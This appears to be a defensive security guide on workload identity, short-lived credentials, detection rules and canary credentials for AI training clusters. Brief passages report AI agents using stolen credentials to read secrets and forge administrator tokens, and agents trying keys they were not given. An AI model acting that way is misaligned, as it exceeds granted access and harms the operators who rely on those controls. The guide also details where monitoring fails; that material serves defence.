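*Your Space is My Zone* (2026) measured such leaks in public AI applications on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and two similar platforms. Its scanner found 3,418 different tokens in source code and container images. It found fewer leaks in logs. The scanner flagged 936 of the Hugging Face applications for printing secrets, and a manual check of 500 confirmed 94, which suggests that about 176 of the 936 did so. But copying an application can spread a careless default widely. Users had made 32,678 public copies of AutoTrain, Hugging Face's own application for training models, which used a web server that by default logs every request, including any login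 token in the address.

Private code probably contains secrets more often than public code. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) finds internal repositories about six times as likely as public ones to contain them, though GitGuardian sells tools that search for secrets and so has an interest in high figures. The company also analysed 33,185 different secrets taken from 6,943 machines in one attack through poisoned software packages. The average secret appeared in nearly nine places, and 59 percent of the machines were build servers, which an inventory of researchers' laptops would miss.

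Google Cloud recommends moving the remaining keys into a secrets manager outside the cluster and letting each workload read only the ones it needs. Without that restriction, a thief who gains access to the manager could read every key. During the July 2026 breach, AI agents with stolen cloud credentials read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager.

### How a job gets its identity

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identity, and SPIRE is its reference software. *AIP* (2026) lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies that use SPIFFE in production. A SPIRE server issues the credentials, and a small program on each node, called a SPIRE agent, passes them to jobs. (It has nothing to do with AI agents.) Suppose the language team in the worked example starts a ten-node job. Following the sequence in SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts*, the cluster would issue its credentials like this:

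1. When a node starts, its SPIRE agent proves to the server which machine it is on. On the company's own hardware, it can use a private key in a TPM, a security chip that never releases the key. On a rented machine, it presents an identity document from the cloud provider.
2. The server gives the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own.
3. The scheduler registers the job with the server. The entry contains a name, such as "language/job-4172", and the conditions a program must meet to use it, such as belonging to that Slurm job on one of those ten nodes.
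4. The server sends the entry to the SPIRE agents on those nodes. Each creates a private key, and the server signs a matching certificate.
5. The training program asks the SPIRE agent for its identity over a connection that exists only inside the machine. It needs no password.
6. The SPIRE agent asks the operating system which program is calling, and checks which job it belongs to. If the answers match the entry, it hands over the certificate and the key.

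The job script therefore contains no secret. By default, certificates last one hour and tokens five minutes, according to SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference*. The SPIRE agent replaces each certificate halfway through its lifetime.

A SPIRE certificate identifies the calling job but does not list what the job may do. *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment* (Vega, 2020) puts access rights outside the project's scope, so each service needs its own rules. Checkpoint storage might let job 4172 write to its own directory and read nothing else. For cloud storage, the job can send a SPIRE token to the provider, which checks the signature and grants temporary access to one role. In the July breach, narrow rights limited what an AI agent could do with a temporary credential it stole from a Hugging Face server. The agent could read that server's own records, but Kubernetes refused its requests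 for stored secrets and wider listings.

An operator can lose much of this benefit through careless registration. If the scheduler registers 50 jobs against all 120 GPU nodes, every SPIRE agent can obtain certificates for all 50 jobs, and so can an intruder with root on any one node. If the scheduler registers each job only against the nodes that run it, and each node runs one job, the intruder can obtain certificates only for the job on that node.

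SPIRE also depends on the systems it consults, including Slurm. GSI's *Slurm — Authentication Service* (2015) describes MUNGE, an authentication service that relies on a key shared by all the machines. An intruder who steals this key can still submit a job in another researcher's name, and SPIRE will issue that job a genuine certificate. Clusters that use workload identity therefore still need separate schedulers.

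The SPIRE server needs the most protection, because anyone who copies its signing key can create any identity. In the July breach, AI agents stole the signing key of OpenAI's package service and made their own administrator tokens, so the lifetime of the original tokens didn't matter. SPIRE can keep its signing key in an external key-management service that signs on request but never releases the key. An intruder on the server could still request signatures, but only while they had access to the server.

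### Making a copy fail elsewhere

Most tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who has them, but a bound credential works only with a private key that its holder never sends.

In mutual TLS, both sides of an encrypted connection prove that they hold the private keys matching their certificates. On an ordinary website, only the server does. Vega recommends certificates over tokens wherever possible, because someone who intercepts a token can reuse it. But if a proxy decrypts the traffic before it reaches the service, the service never receives the job's proof.

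DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) solves this by putting the proof in the request. The issuer adds a fingerprint of the job's public key to the token, and the job signs a short statement of each request's address and type. NHIMG's *DPoP sender constrained tokens change the OAuth theft model* explains that the service checks the signature, the request details and the link to the token before it allows access. A thief who copies a token from a log cannot use it without the job's private key. Operators can also limit each token to one receiving service, but IETF's *RFC 9449*, which defines DPoP, says many have found this "prohibitively cumbersome". Inside a cluster, where the operator controls both ends, mutual TLS is usually simpler.

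The protection from binding depends on where the private key is stored. SPIRE gives the job its key, so the key is stored in ordinary memory.

| What the thief has | Bearer token | Bound, key in memory | Bound, key in a security chip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A copy of the token or certificate | Works anywhere | Fails | Fails |
| A copy of the job's memory | Works anywhere | Works anywhere until it expires | Fails |
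| Control of the machine | Works anywhere | Works anywhere | Works only through that machine |

A security chip often takes tens of milliseconds or more to produce a signature, but a job that keeps its connections open needs few signatures. Where a chip is impractical, storage can accept each identity only from the nodes that run the job, so a copied key fails on other machines.

None of these measures stops an intruder who stays on the machine. *Federating Trust Perimeters* (2026) notes that SPIRE's local interface, by design, requires no authentication. Malicious code inside the job, perhaps from a poisoned package, meets the same conditions as the real program and receives a new certificate whenever it asks. An intruder with root can imitate any job on the node, or relay requests from outside so they appear to come from the right address. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) raises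 a similar problem with AI agents, whose workload identities confirm what they are but not how they behave.

### How much a short life helps

If a thief copies a credential at a random moment, it has on average half its lifetime left. That is 30 minutes for a one-hour token and 45 days for a 90-day key, which is 2,160 times as long.

Early renewal reduces the ratio to 1,440. SPIRE replaces a one-hour certificate after 30 minutes, so the job always holds one with 30 to 60 minutes left, or 45 on average. But 45 days is too low for many static keys because nobody replaces them. GitGuardian retested secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64 percent still worked in January 2026.

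METR's thief used an average of roughly $1,200 worth of credits an hour. At that rate, a single stolen copy of a one-hour credential would have cost METR about $1,200 at most. That limit applies only to a thief who takes one copy and leaves, because an intruder who kept returning while the server was open could have collected a new credential each time.

A thief can still do harm in the minutes before a short-lived credential expires. On a fast internal link, a thief with a job's one-hour storage credential can copy a large model's weights long before the hour is up. They could store the copy on a compromised node and send it out slowly, long after the credential had expired. A thief with an administrator's credential can do lasting damage even faster by creating a new account. Services should therefore never let a short-lived credential create a longer-lived one without separate approval.

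### Runs that last for weeks

A 60-day run that renews credentials every half hour needs 2,880 renewals per node, or 5.76 million across 2,000 nodes. If one in a million failed and each failure stopped the job, the run would stop about six times, so the software has to retry failed renewals.

A more common problem is a program that reads its certificate only at startup and cannot open new connections once that certificate expires an hour later. Operators can find this by running a short test job with certificates that last five minutes. Services also tend to check a certificate only when a connection opens, so a thief can stay connected after the certificate expires. Storage servers should close connections after an hour or so and make the job open new ones.

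Renewals put little load on the server. Two thousand nodes renewing every 30 minutes make about 1.1 requests per second on average. The requests may all arrive together if the nodes started together, but a SPIRE server accepts up to 500 signing requests per second from each network address. If an issuer has less capacity, a random delay before each renewal spreads out the requests. Routine checks are a bigger load. Each SPIRE agent contacts the server every five seconds, which makes 400 checks per second across the 2,000 nodes, and SPIFFE's *Scaling SPIRE* identifies the database behind these checks as the usual bottleneck. For 5,000 nodes and 10,000 workloads, it suggests eight servers with 16 processor cores each, as a rough guide.

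Restarting the whole cluster can cause a worse delay. By default, the SPIRE server lets only one node per second prove its identity from any one IP address. If a load balancer makes all 2,000 nodes appear to share an address, the last one waits 33 minutes. With eight GPUs per node at $2 per GPU-hour, the idle time costs about $18,000. Operators can avoid this by configuring the load balancer to pass on each node's real address and the server to accept it.

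*AIP*, which proposes a different identity system for AI agents, argues that certificates take too long to issue for agents that exist only briefly. Under SPIRE's default settings, a new registration can take about ten seconds to reach a node, which is trivial for a training run but significant for a sandbox that lasts a minute. The operator can avoid this delay by preparing a pool of sandboxes that already have identities.

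### When the issuer fails

If the SPIRE server stops, one-hour certificates start expiring 30 minutes later. The GPUs can usually continue exchanging gradients, because the fabric doesn't require certificates, but the job can't open new connections to storage. If the program treats a failed checkpoint as a fatal error, the run ends. The program should save the checkpoint on the nodes' own disks, continue training, and retry the write to storage later.

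Running several SPIRE servers with a replicated database removes the most likely cause of an outage. SPIRE servers can also form two tiers, in which the lower tier keeps issuing certificates while the top one is down.

The other option is to use longer-lived certificates. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* describes a setting that keeps every certificate valid for at least another 24 hours. It requires certificates that last at least 36 hours, and the server's own signing certificate, which lasts 24 hours by default, must outlast them. A stolen certificate would then have 30 hours left on average, 40 times as long as before. Spare servers are a better choice for most clusters, and any job that can read finished weights should keep the one-hour certificates.

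### Storage that accepts only static keys

Some older storage systems accept only a fixed key. The operator can put a gateway in front of these systems to hold the key and check each job's certificate. If the storage supports temporary links, the gateway can issue a link that gives access to one file for a few minutes, so the data does not have to pass through the gateway. Otherwise the gateway has to carry all the traffic, which requires several fast servers when checkpoints are large.

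If a gateway is too slow or expensive, a secrets manager can check each job's identity and then give it the key. This keeps the key out of scripts and images, but the job still holds a copy that would work elsewhere. Each team should have its own key, and the storage should accept it only from that team's nodes.

The operator can replace these keys without stopping a run if the storage accepts two at once. They create a second key, wait until every job has loaded it, and then delete the first. If keys are replaced weekly, a stolen key stays valid for 3.5 days on average instead of 45.

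### Researchers and administrators

A thief with a researcher's login can submit a job and receive a valid workload identity for it, so staff logins need to be at least as hard to steal as workload credentials. A hardware security key holds a private key and signs a login only for the site that registered it, so a fake sign-on page gets nothing it can use on the real one. Malware on a researcher's laptop can still copy the session token that the browser stores after login, so sessions should be short. For SSH, the company can issue certificates that last one working day instead of leaving public keys on the login host for years.

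RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends restricting access to weights by role and privilege. Google Cloud advises limiting shell access and debugging on nodes, because encrypting a machine's memory does not protect the weights from users with node-level access.

Even the few people who need such access don't need it all the time. Six administrators with permanent rights have a combined 1,008 hours of privileged access a week. If each requests two one-hour periods a week, the total falls to 12 hours, and someone with a stolen administrator login can do little the rest of the time. However, an intruder already on an administrator's laptop can wait for one of those hours, so administrators should use a separate machine for privileged work.

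The most dangerous actions should require approval from a second person. These include copying weights outside a job, changing the outbound limits and changing who may register identities. Suppose a company has ten administrators, each with a 1 percent chance of having their account taken over in a given year. The chance that a thief gets at least one account is 9.6 percent, but the chance of getting two or more is 0.4 percent. These figures assume that the takeovers are independent, but a thief who controls the company's sign-on service could take over all ten accounts at once, so approvals should also require each person's hardware key.

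The approver needs to see the exact command on a different device from the one that requested it. If requests arrive thirty times a day, people will approve them without reading them, so routine maintenance should run as reviewed, automated jobs that need no individual approval. Each approval should expire within an hour so that an intruder cannot use one from the day before.

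## Detecting stolen credentials

Short lifetimes and approvals limit what an intruder can do with a stolen credential, but an intruder who stays on a node can still act as the job running there. Ordinary logging rarely reveals this because each system keeps its own log, where the intruder's activity looks like permitted use of a valid credential.

Enhanced monitoring records when a program reads a secret, when an issuer gives out a credential, and when someone presents a credential to a service, then joins these records. Mismatches between them can reveal a theft that no single log would. If a service accepts a token that the issuer has no record of, someone has probably copied the issuer's signing key. If the issuer gives a credential to a job that the scheduler lists as finished, someone may be impersonating the job. *Evaluating Behavioral Context for Interpretable IAM Policy Risk Scoring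 in Cloud Environments* (2026) notes that research on cloud access often analyses permissions, identities, requests and behaviour separately.

To join the records, the operator needs an identifier that appears in all of them, such as a token's serial number or a fingerprint computed from the token. The logs should never contain the token itself, because a log full of working tokens is worth stealing. The machines' clocks must also agree to within about a second, or the events will appear in the wrong order.

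### Why watch use instead of outbound traffic

Some security products search outgoing traffic for text that looks like a password or key. They are good at catching accidental leaks, such as a researcher pasting a key into a public website. A thief can easily avoid them by encrypting the key, encoding it or splitting it across a few DNS lookups.

However the key was stolen, the thief usually has to present it to a service in a form the service recognises. The service can then log the time, the sender's address and the request.

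This approach has three gaps. The service may belong to another company, as it did in METR's case, and the victim may see only part of the record. Some secrets, such as a key that decrypts a stolen backup, work without contacting any service. The first use may also do all the damage, so operators also need to watch who reads secrets and who receives credentials.

### What each log shows and misses

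| Log | What it shows | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identity provider (the staff sign-on service) | Logins, devices and second factors | What a thief does with a session token copied after login |
| Cloud audit log | Calls that create, change or delete cloud resources, including permissions | Reads of individual stored files, unless the operator turns on that setting |
| Kubernetes audit log | Requests to the control plane, such as fetching a stored secret or opening a shell in a container | A program reading a secret that Kubernetes has already placed in its container |
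| Secrets manager | Which identity fetched which secret, and when | What happens to the secret afterwards |
| Storage access log | Which identity read or wrote which files | Which program made the request and, on many shared file systems, which person |
| Host sensors | Which program opened a file or started a connection | RDMA data, and everything after an intruder with root turns the sensor off |
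| Name lookups | Which server names each machine looked up | Connections made directly to a numerical address |
| Flow records | Which machines connected, when, and how much data they exchanged | The identity behind the connection and the content |

The credential issuer's log links a token to a job, and the scheduler's records link the job to its nodes and to the person who submitted it. Together, these links make it possible to match entries across the other records.

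Several of these logs need setting up before they are useful. A self-managed Kubernetes cluster writes no audit log until the operator supplies a policy specifying what to record. For AWS, *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) advises turning on CloudTrail, the AWS audit log, in every account and collecting the logs in one separate archive account. An analyst can then write each alert rule once for all accounts. The separate account also protects the evidence, as the Logging zone does in the worked example.

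Cloud logs also tend to hide who is responsible for an action, because users often take on a temporary role first and the log then lists their actions under that role. Nandan, Brautbar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Anomaly Detection for Cloud Cybersecurity via Graph Neural Networks*, wrote software that traces each action back to the original account through access keys and session names. When it cannot find the account, it uses the identity in the log entry.

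Records of issued credentials take up little space. If 2,000 nodes each renew a certificate every half hour and each entry is 500 bytes, the log grows by 48 megabytes a day, or under 18 gigabytes a year. Operators can therefore keep these entries for at least a year, which matters because some thefts last for months. Storage and host logs are much larger, and many operators will have to keep only summaries after the first few weeks.

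An intruder may also stop a machine from sending log entries. The Logging zone should raise an alert when a sensor that normally reports every minute stops reporting, although crashed machines will cause most of these alerts.

### Detection rules

**A process reads a secret it does not need.** Only a few programs on a training node need to open the file that holds the job's token, so the host sensor can check any program that opens it against a list of expected ones. *Towards Context-Aware Cloud Anomaly Detection* (2025) includes sample records in which a program opens the system's password file, then a file of application credentials 15 seconds later, and the machine connects to an outside address 55 seconds after that. Each event is common by itself, but the sequence is worth checking. Backup programs cause many false alarms because they read everything. So do AI coding agents, which often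 open settings files to find out how a project works.

**A credential appears outside its zone or job.** The rule compares the address a credential was used from with the nodes the scheduler assigned to the job. Similarly, a build server's key should never come from a login host. False alarms often follow hardware failures, because when the scheduler moves a job to a spare node, the storage log may show the new address before the scheduler's record arrives. Waiting a minute before raising the alert removes most of these false alarms. The rule fails if a proxy or load balancer replaces the sender's address with its own.

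**One identity is active in two places.** For staff, the usual rule flags two logins too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time. VPNs trigger it constantly because they make a laptop appear to be somewhere else. A job's identity is normally active in several places, since a ten-node job runs on ten machines. But each node has its own SPIRE certificate, so the operator can look for one certificate in use on two nodes. This can happen without theft when someone copies a running virtual machine, but that is rare on a training cluster.

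**A job requests a burst of tokens.** A ten-node job that renews its certificates every half hour makes 20 requests an hour. An intruder collecting credentials may make many more, but so can a broken job. If a program crashes at startup and restarts every 20 seconds on all ten nodes, the job makes 1,800 requests an hour. Analysts can explain most of these bursts by comparing the number of requests with the number of restarts in the scheduler's records.

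**A job calls permission-management functions.** A training job has no reason to create a user, change a role or issue a key, so a single attempt should trigger an alert, even if the cloud provider refuses it. Thieves also tend to start with recognisable checks. *Beyond valid credentials* (McCloskey, 2026) describes two credential-harvesting platforms that first looked up which AWS account a stolen key belonged to, then listed the AI models available there, then tried to run several of them. Ordinary software often makes the first of these calls when it starts, so an alert for these checks should require the full sequence. Most false alarms come from infrastructure teams that run their setup tools as ordinary jobs.

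**A machine scans internal addresses.** Flow records show how many other machines each machine tries to contact and how many attempts the network blocks. Default deny makes this rule much more useful. A sandbox in the worked example can open connections only to the two log servers, so attempts to reach 20 others stand out. But a compromised GPU node can reach 193 servers, so an intruder there could scan most of the cluster without being blocked. Large jobs also look like scans when they start, because each node contacts many others, and the company's own vulnerability scanner will trigger the rule every time it runs. An intruder who tries one address an hour could check 200 servers in just over eight days without causing a burst of connections.

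**Someone creates a new administrator account.** Every new account should match an approved request. The rule also has to cover less obvious equivalents, such as a second key for an existing administrator, a new SSH key on a login host, or a new entry in the SPIRE server. Emergency repairs cause most false alarms, because people make the change first and file the request later. A company with ten administrators makes few such changes, so staff can check all of them.

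### Regular jobs and irregular researchers

Most of these rules need a baseline of normal activity, which is unusually easy to define for training jobs. A 60-day run reads the same data set, saves checkpoints at fixed intervals, renews its certificates every half hour and contacts the same few services throughout. The operator can predict much of this from the job's settings before it starts.

New jobs have no history, so the baseline should describe a type of job, such as the language team's fine-tuning runs. The operator can also compare the nodes within one job. If only one node out of 2,000 contacts the secrets manager, that node needs checking, even if the job is new. One node often has extra duties, such as sending measurements to the experiment tracker, so it needs its own baseline. The comparison will miss a poisoned package that does the same thing on every node.

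Research work is much less predictable because researchers try new tools, read colleagues' data, debug at night and change projects. In *Hopper*, Ho, Dhiman and colleagues (2021) found a similar contrast in 15 months of logins between machines on Dropbox's corporate network. After they removed entries that did not represent real remote access, about 19.5 million logins remained. Roughly 30 automated patterns, such as one server copying files to another, accounted for more than 16 million of them.

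People caused most of the unexpected logins. An alert for every login that followed a new route would have fired more than 24,000 times, or over 1,600 times a month. The causes included staff going on call, new employees, and people returning from a long holiday. The same would happen in a research team, probably more often. It is therefore better to use strict baselines for jobs and specific rules for people.

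A baseline can also include an intruder's behaviour if the intruder is already active while the software learns what is normal. Nandan and colleagues found that a burst of "access denied" errors during this period could teach their model to treat such errors as routine. They changed the training so that the model scored these events as unusual no matter how often they occurred.

### Finding lateral movement in login records

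Hopper, the system that Ho and colleagues built, looks for two properties that most lateral movement shares. The intruder switches to someone else's credentials and then reaches a machine that the original user could not access.

Suppose an intruder takes over Alice's laptop and logs in to a shared server as Alice. There the intruder steals Bob's credentials and uses them to log in to a database. The database's log shows only a normal login by Bob. Hopper looks for logins to the shared server in the 24 hours before Bob's login, 24 hours being the longest session Dropbox allowed. If they all lead back to Alice, she is the apparent source of Bob's login. Hopper then raises an alert if Alice has not used the database in, for example, the past 30 days.

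If Bob had also logged in to the shared server that day, the logs would not show whether he or Alice went on to the database. In cases like this, Hopper scores how rare the route is and raises an alert only for the highest scores. The security team decides how many of these alerts it can handle each day.

The researchers tested Hopper on one attack by a professional team of testers and 326 simulated attacks. It detected 309 of the 327, or 94.5 percent, with fewer than nine false alarms a day. The best earlier system would have produced nearly eight times as many false alarms to detect the same number of attacks.

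An operator would have to adapt Hopper for a training cluster. Every job switches credentials, because a researcher submits it under her own name and it then runs under a workload identity. The scheduler's records link the two, so the operator could check whether a job reaches something that its submitter could not. Hopper also skips machines and users less than a week old to avoid false alarms, so it would never check sandboxes that last a few minutes.

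Ho and colleagues assumed a human intruder who logs in by hand and excluded malware that spreads by itself. An AI agent using stolen credentials would leave similar login records, so their method should still apply, but their test doesn't show how well. An intruder who moves between machines by submitting a job to Slurm may leave no login record.

Later studies report impressive results with machine learning, but the results are hard to compare. In *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, Larroche (2026) examined how researchers had used two popular public data sets. One contains 58 days of logs from a real network of about 16,000 machines at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The other comes from a simulated network of 1,000 workstations. Larroche found that six detectors had each been tested on a different part of the Los Alamos logs.

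Some of the choices made the task easier than it would be in practice. One study kept only the accounts that the attackers had compromised, which removed all false alarms about other accounts, but a real security team does not know in advance which accounts are compromised. On the simulated network, two studies labelled all traffic from a compromised machine as malicious, including its ordinary background traffic. One counted 40.6 million connections in the data and the other 7.8 million. Larroche retested three widely cited methods under consistent rules and got results that differed significantly from the published ones. Neither data set comes from a training cluster. An operator should therefore give little weight to a vendor's or researcher's accuracy figure until the detector has run on the operator's own logs.

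Nandan and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike studied real cloud logs from five organisations. Their model represents accounts and resources as points in a graph and each action as a link between them. It learns which links are likely, flags the unlikely ones, and updates itself as accounts and resources change. It cut alerts to about one an hour, from thousands with conventional methods. It also flagged ten times as many events of medium or higher risk as the comparison rules did.

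The number of attacks the model missed is unknown because nobody checked the events it did not flag. A model can produce few alerts by missing attacks, so the low alert numbers are evidence that the workload is manageable, but not yet that the model detects credential theft. New resources also caused bursts of alerts, which would be a problem in a cluster that creates storage areas for every project. The model records only which storage bucket (a top-level container for files) an account used, so if two teams keep checkpoints in one bucket, it cannot distinguish a job reading its own team's weights from one reading the other team's. Giving each team its own bucket would fix this.

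Cloud providers sell detectors, such as AWS GuardDuty, which an operator can turn on immediately. *Graph Neural Network Based Adaptive Threat Detection* (2025) criticises these products because their closed designs make them hard to extend and their results hard to interpret. The detectors also have no information about which Slurm job runs on which node unless the operator supplies it, so they can supplement the job-based rules but not replace them.

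### Canary credentials

A canary credential is a fake credential that the operator plants so that any use of it reveals an intruder. It needs no baseline of normal use, because no legitimate program uses it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) applies the same principle to fake cloud resources. It assumes an intruder who has working credentials and understands cloud systems, but has no legitimate reason to touch the decoy.

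Canaries work best in the places attackers search first. Datadog describes attackers taking SSH keys, tokens, Kubernetes secrets and cloud keys from an exposed cluster running Ray, a framework for spreading AI programs over many machines. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) examines credential theft from other exposed AI systems, including gateways that pass requests to several model providers. A training cluster should have canaries in home directories, old notebooks, container images, build servers and the settings of every sandbox. The secrets manager can also hold one under a tempting name.

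Each place needs a different canary, or the alert will not show where the thief found it. For example, an alert from a canary built into a container image shows only that someone searched one of the many machines running that image. If each node creates its own canary when it starts, the alert identifies which node the thief searched.

A canary must also be useless to the thief. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) planted AWS credentials on decoy servers and gave them a role that denied every request for a resource. A harmless call that reports which account a key belongs to still succeeded, which helped convince thieves that the keys were real. Over six days, an automated campaign collected more than 50 of these credentials. In one theft, the thief tried to run AWS's cheapest AI text model 19 times, starting ten seconds after receiving the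 keys.

CyberDesserts' *Compromised in 90 seconds* (2026) reports that over five days in May, most AWS keys taken from a decoy AI system were tested in under 90 seconds, by six apparently independent operators. Other thieves wait for hours, and a careful one may never test a key.

The chance of catching such a thief depends on how many real credentials are stored with the canary. If a node holds four real credentials and one canary, and the thief tries one at random, the chance of an alert is 20 percent. If the thief does the same on ten nodes, the chance rises to 89 percent. But a thief who already knows which credential to take, such as an insider, is unlikely to touch a canary. Experienced thieves can also recognise canaries from some popular services, so an operator with valuable weights should create its own canaries.

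Many canary credentials are AWS keys, which are less useful in a cluster with no route to the internet because an intruder cannot test them without first taking them out of the cluster. The operator should therefore also plant credentials for internal services, such as a fake key for checkpoint storage, and set the storage servers to raise an alert when anyone tries to use it.

False alarms from canary keys are rare. A new employee may find a key and try it, or a secret scanner may test every key it finds to see which still work. AI agents could become a more common cause, since several of the models that reached real systems in 2026 did so by reusing exposed credentials. If the company's own agent uses a canary key, there may be no thief, but the operator still needs to know that the agent tries keys it was not given.

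A canary alert also gives little evidence of how the thief got in. In one of hrbrmstr's cases, the address that used a credential had never appeared in the decoy servers' logs, so the route remained unknown.

### The Dragos experiment

Canaries can also reveal thefts from other companies' systems, where the owner of the secret has no logs. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the security company Dragos tested this between July and November 2026 by putting canaries into about two million prompts to AI services, and found breaches at three providers.

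KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* describes canary prompts that each contained web links and credentials, including AWS keys for empty accounts with full logging. Each secret appeared in only one prompt, so Dragos could trace any use of it to the exact prompt, model, route and privacy setting.

In the largest breach, attackers took every request Dragos sent to one provider during a few short periods in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, some of them in requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers were copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems, though nobody has confirmed this. Secrets Dragos had sent to two providers also turned up on the same rented server, which suggests one attacker had broken into both.

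The attackers' behavior largely matched the detection rules above. They tested some keys within hours, listed storage buckets, searched for more secrets and tried to add their own users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the keys appeared in tens of thousands of calls to AWS. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three providers knew it had been breached until Dragos told them.

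Some of the stolen prompts were sent with Zero Data Retention, a setting that is supposed to keep the provider from routinely storing them. That setting cannot stop an intruder who copies requests as they arrive. Dragos also found that a Chinese AI lab had opened links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models. Someone shared one of the links in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos sent the prompt, so a copy must have survived somewhere. A link is weaker evidence of theft than a key, because automatic previews and safety scanners also open links.

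OpenRouter, a company that passes requests to many AI providers, responded by removing three of them. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to keep testing the rest. Neither company has named the providers, and KBY Technologies notes that the three OpenRouter removed may not be the three that Dragos found.

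Many training clusters send prompts to outside models, for example to grade answers or run coding agents. An operator can add a unique canary key to a small share of those prompts with little overhead. This detects thieves only if they try the keys rather than just read the text.

### Staff privacy

The same logs record when people work, where they log in from, which files they open and, in some systems, what they type to an AI model. Staff who discover this by accident may start using personal machines and accounts, which the company cannot monitor.

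Ho and colleagues allowed only authorised security employees to see Dropbox's login data, shared no identifying information outside the company, and had the legal, privacy and security teams review the project. An operator can also leave the content of files and prompts out of the logs, since most rules need only the time, identity, address and service. Analysts can work with pseudonyms until an alert justifies looking up a name, and the operator can require a second person to approve any search about a particular employee.

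The company should tell staff what it records and for how long, and promise not to use the records to judge their performance. In some countries, it must also consult employee representatives first. Monitoring compute jobs more closely than staff also helps protect staff privacy, because most of the detailed records then concern machines.

### A stolen token in four logs

Suppose job 4172 is fine-tuning the language team's trillion-parameter model on nodes 11 to 20. Its storage tokens last an hour and grant read access to the model's weights. A poisoned package in the job copies one token into the team's shared directory. An attacker who has taken over a researcher's notebook on node 37 finds the token there and uses it to copy the weights.

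The storage servers accept bearer tokens and sit behind a load balancer, so their log doesn't include the sender's real address. The theft produces these four entries:

| Time | Log | Entry | Likely innocent explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 02:10:00 | Credential issuer | Gave token 7f3a to job 4172 on node 14 | Each node receives a new token every half hour |
| 02:21:40 | Host sensor on node 14 | A Python program opened the token file again | The training program rereads the file after a failed request |
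| 02:25:00 | Flow records | Node 37 received 690 GB through the load balancer in the past minute | The job on node 37 is loading its own checkpoint |
| 02:25:00 | Storage access log | Token 7f3a read 690 GB of weights in the past minute | Job 4172 is restarting from a checkpoint |

The issuer's entry links token 7f3a to job 4172, and the scheduler's records show that the job runs only on nodes 11 to 20. The flow records show that none of those nodes received much data from checkpoint storage in that minute, while node 37 received the same amount that was read with the token. Two jobs could load checkpoints of similar size at once, so the rule also requires an extra read of the token file within the past hour. The four entries together meet the rule's conditions, so it raises an alert at 02:25:20.

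The copy began at 02:24:05 over a 100 Gb/s link, so by then the thief has copied about 940 gigabytes, nearly half of the weights. But the data is still on node 37, and under a combined outbound limit of 10 Mb/s, the full weights would take 28 hours to leave the cluster even with 16-fold compression. If the thief had used the token to read a one-kilobyte key, this rule would have missed it because the transfer would have been too small to match between the logs.

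## Setting alert thresholds and testing the controls

A detection rule can catch nearly every theft and still be useless. Almost all the events in a cluster's logs are legitimate, so even a very low false-positive rate produces far more false alerts than true ones, and analysts stop looking at any of them.

### The base-rate problem

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, brought this problem to the attention of security researchers. The calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability that an alert is real:

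P(theft given an alert) = (b × d) ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here the base rate, b, is the share of all events that are malicious. The detection rate, d, is the share of malicious events that raise an alert, and the false-alarm rate, f, is the share of benign events that do.

Suppose a company records ten million login events a day, ten of them malicious. A detector that catches 99 percent of malicious events and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of innocent ones raises about 10 true alerts and 10,000 false ones, so each alert has roughly a one in 1,000 chance of being real. If each alert takes 20 minutes to check, the company needs more than 400 analysts working eight-hour shifts every day.

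Catching every malicious event would hardly change this. The company needs a false-alarm rate of about one in a million to get down to ten false alerts a day, at which point half the alerts would be real. At that rate, even a detector that missed half the malicious events would raise five true alerts for every ten false ones.

Most clusters probably see far fewer than ten malicious logins a day. If one theft a year produces ten malicious logins, a detector with a one-in-a-million false-alarm rate raises about 3,650 false alerts a year and ten true ones. The true alerts will probably come close together and involve the same few accounts, so grouping alerts by account makes them easier to notice.

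Axelsson's example was a small site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 and a detection rate of 70 percent, 58 percent of alerts would be real. If the false-alarm rate were one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be real, even if the detector caught every intrusion. Axelsson thought staff would ignore a system if half its alarms were false, but he based this on studies of power stations and factories because nobody had tested it in computer security. His comparison of detectors is too old to be much use for judging current products, but the arithmetic still applies.

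Applying a rule to fewer events is often an easier way to reduce false alerts than making the rule more accurate. A rule with a 0.1 percent false-alarm rate produces one false alert a day if it covers only 1,000 events a day, such as changes to permissions. Canary credentials work so well because they have almost no legitimate uses, so few harmless events can trigger an alert.

Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* for analysing false alerts as deeply as real detections. If replacing failed nodes causes 6,000 of the 10,000 false alerts, adding one exception to the rule can remove all 6,000. But a thief can try to imitate any exempted activity, so this exception should apply only when the scheduler's records show a node replacement at that time.

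### Combining signals

An operator can reduce false alerts by requiring two rules to fire on the same event. Suppose each rule flags 99 percent of malicious events and 0.1 percent of innocent ones. If their errors are independent, an alert that requires both rules will flag about 98 percent of malicious events and one in a million innocent ones.

Errors are rarely independent. In the stolen storage token example, a fault in the storage servers could make the training program reread its token file and reload its checkpoint, which would produce two of the four suspicious entries. The table shows how quickly the benefit shrinks when one benign cause can set off both rules.

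| Chance that the second rule also fires on a false alert from the first | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% (independent) | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 100 | 9% |
| 20% | 2,000 | 0.5% |
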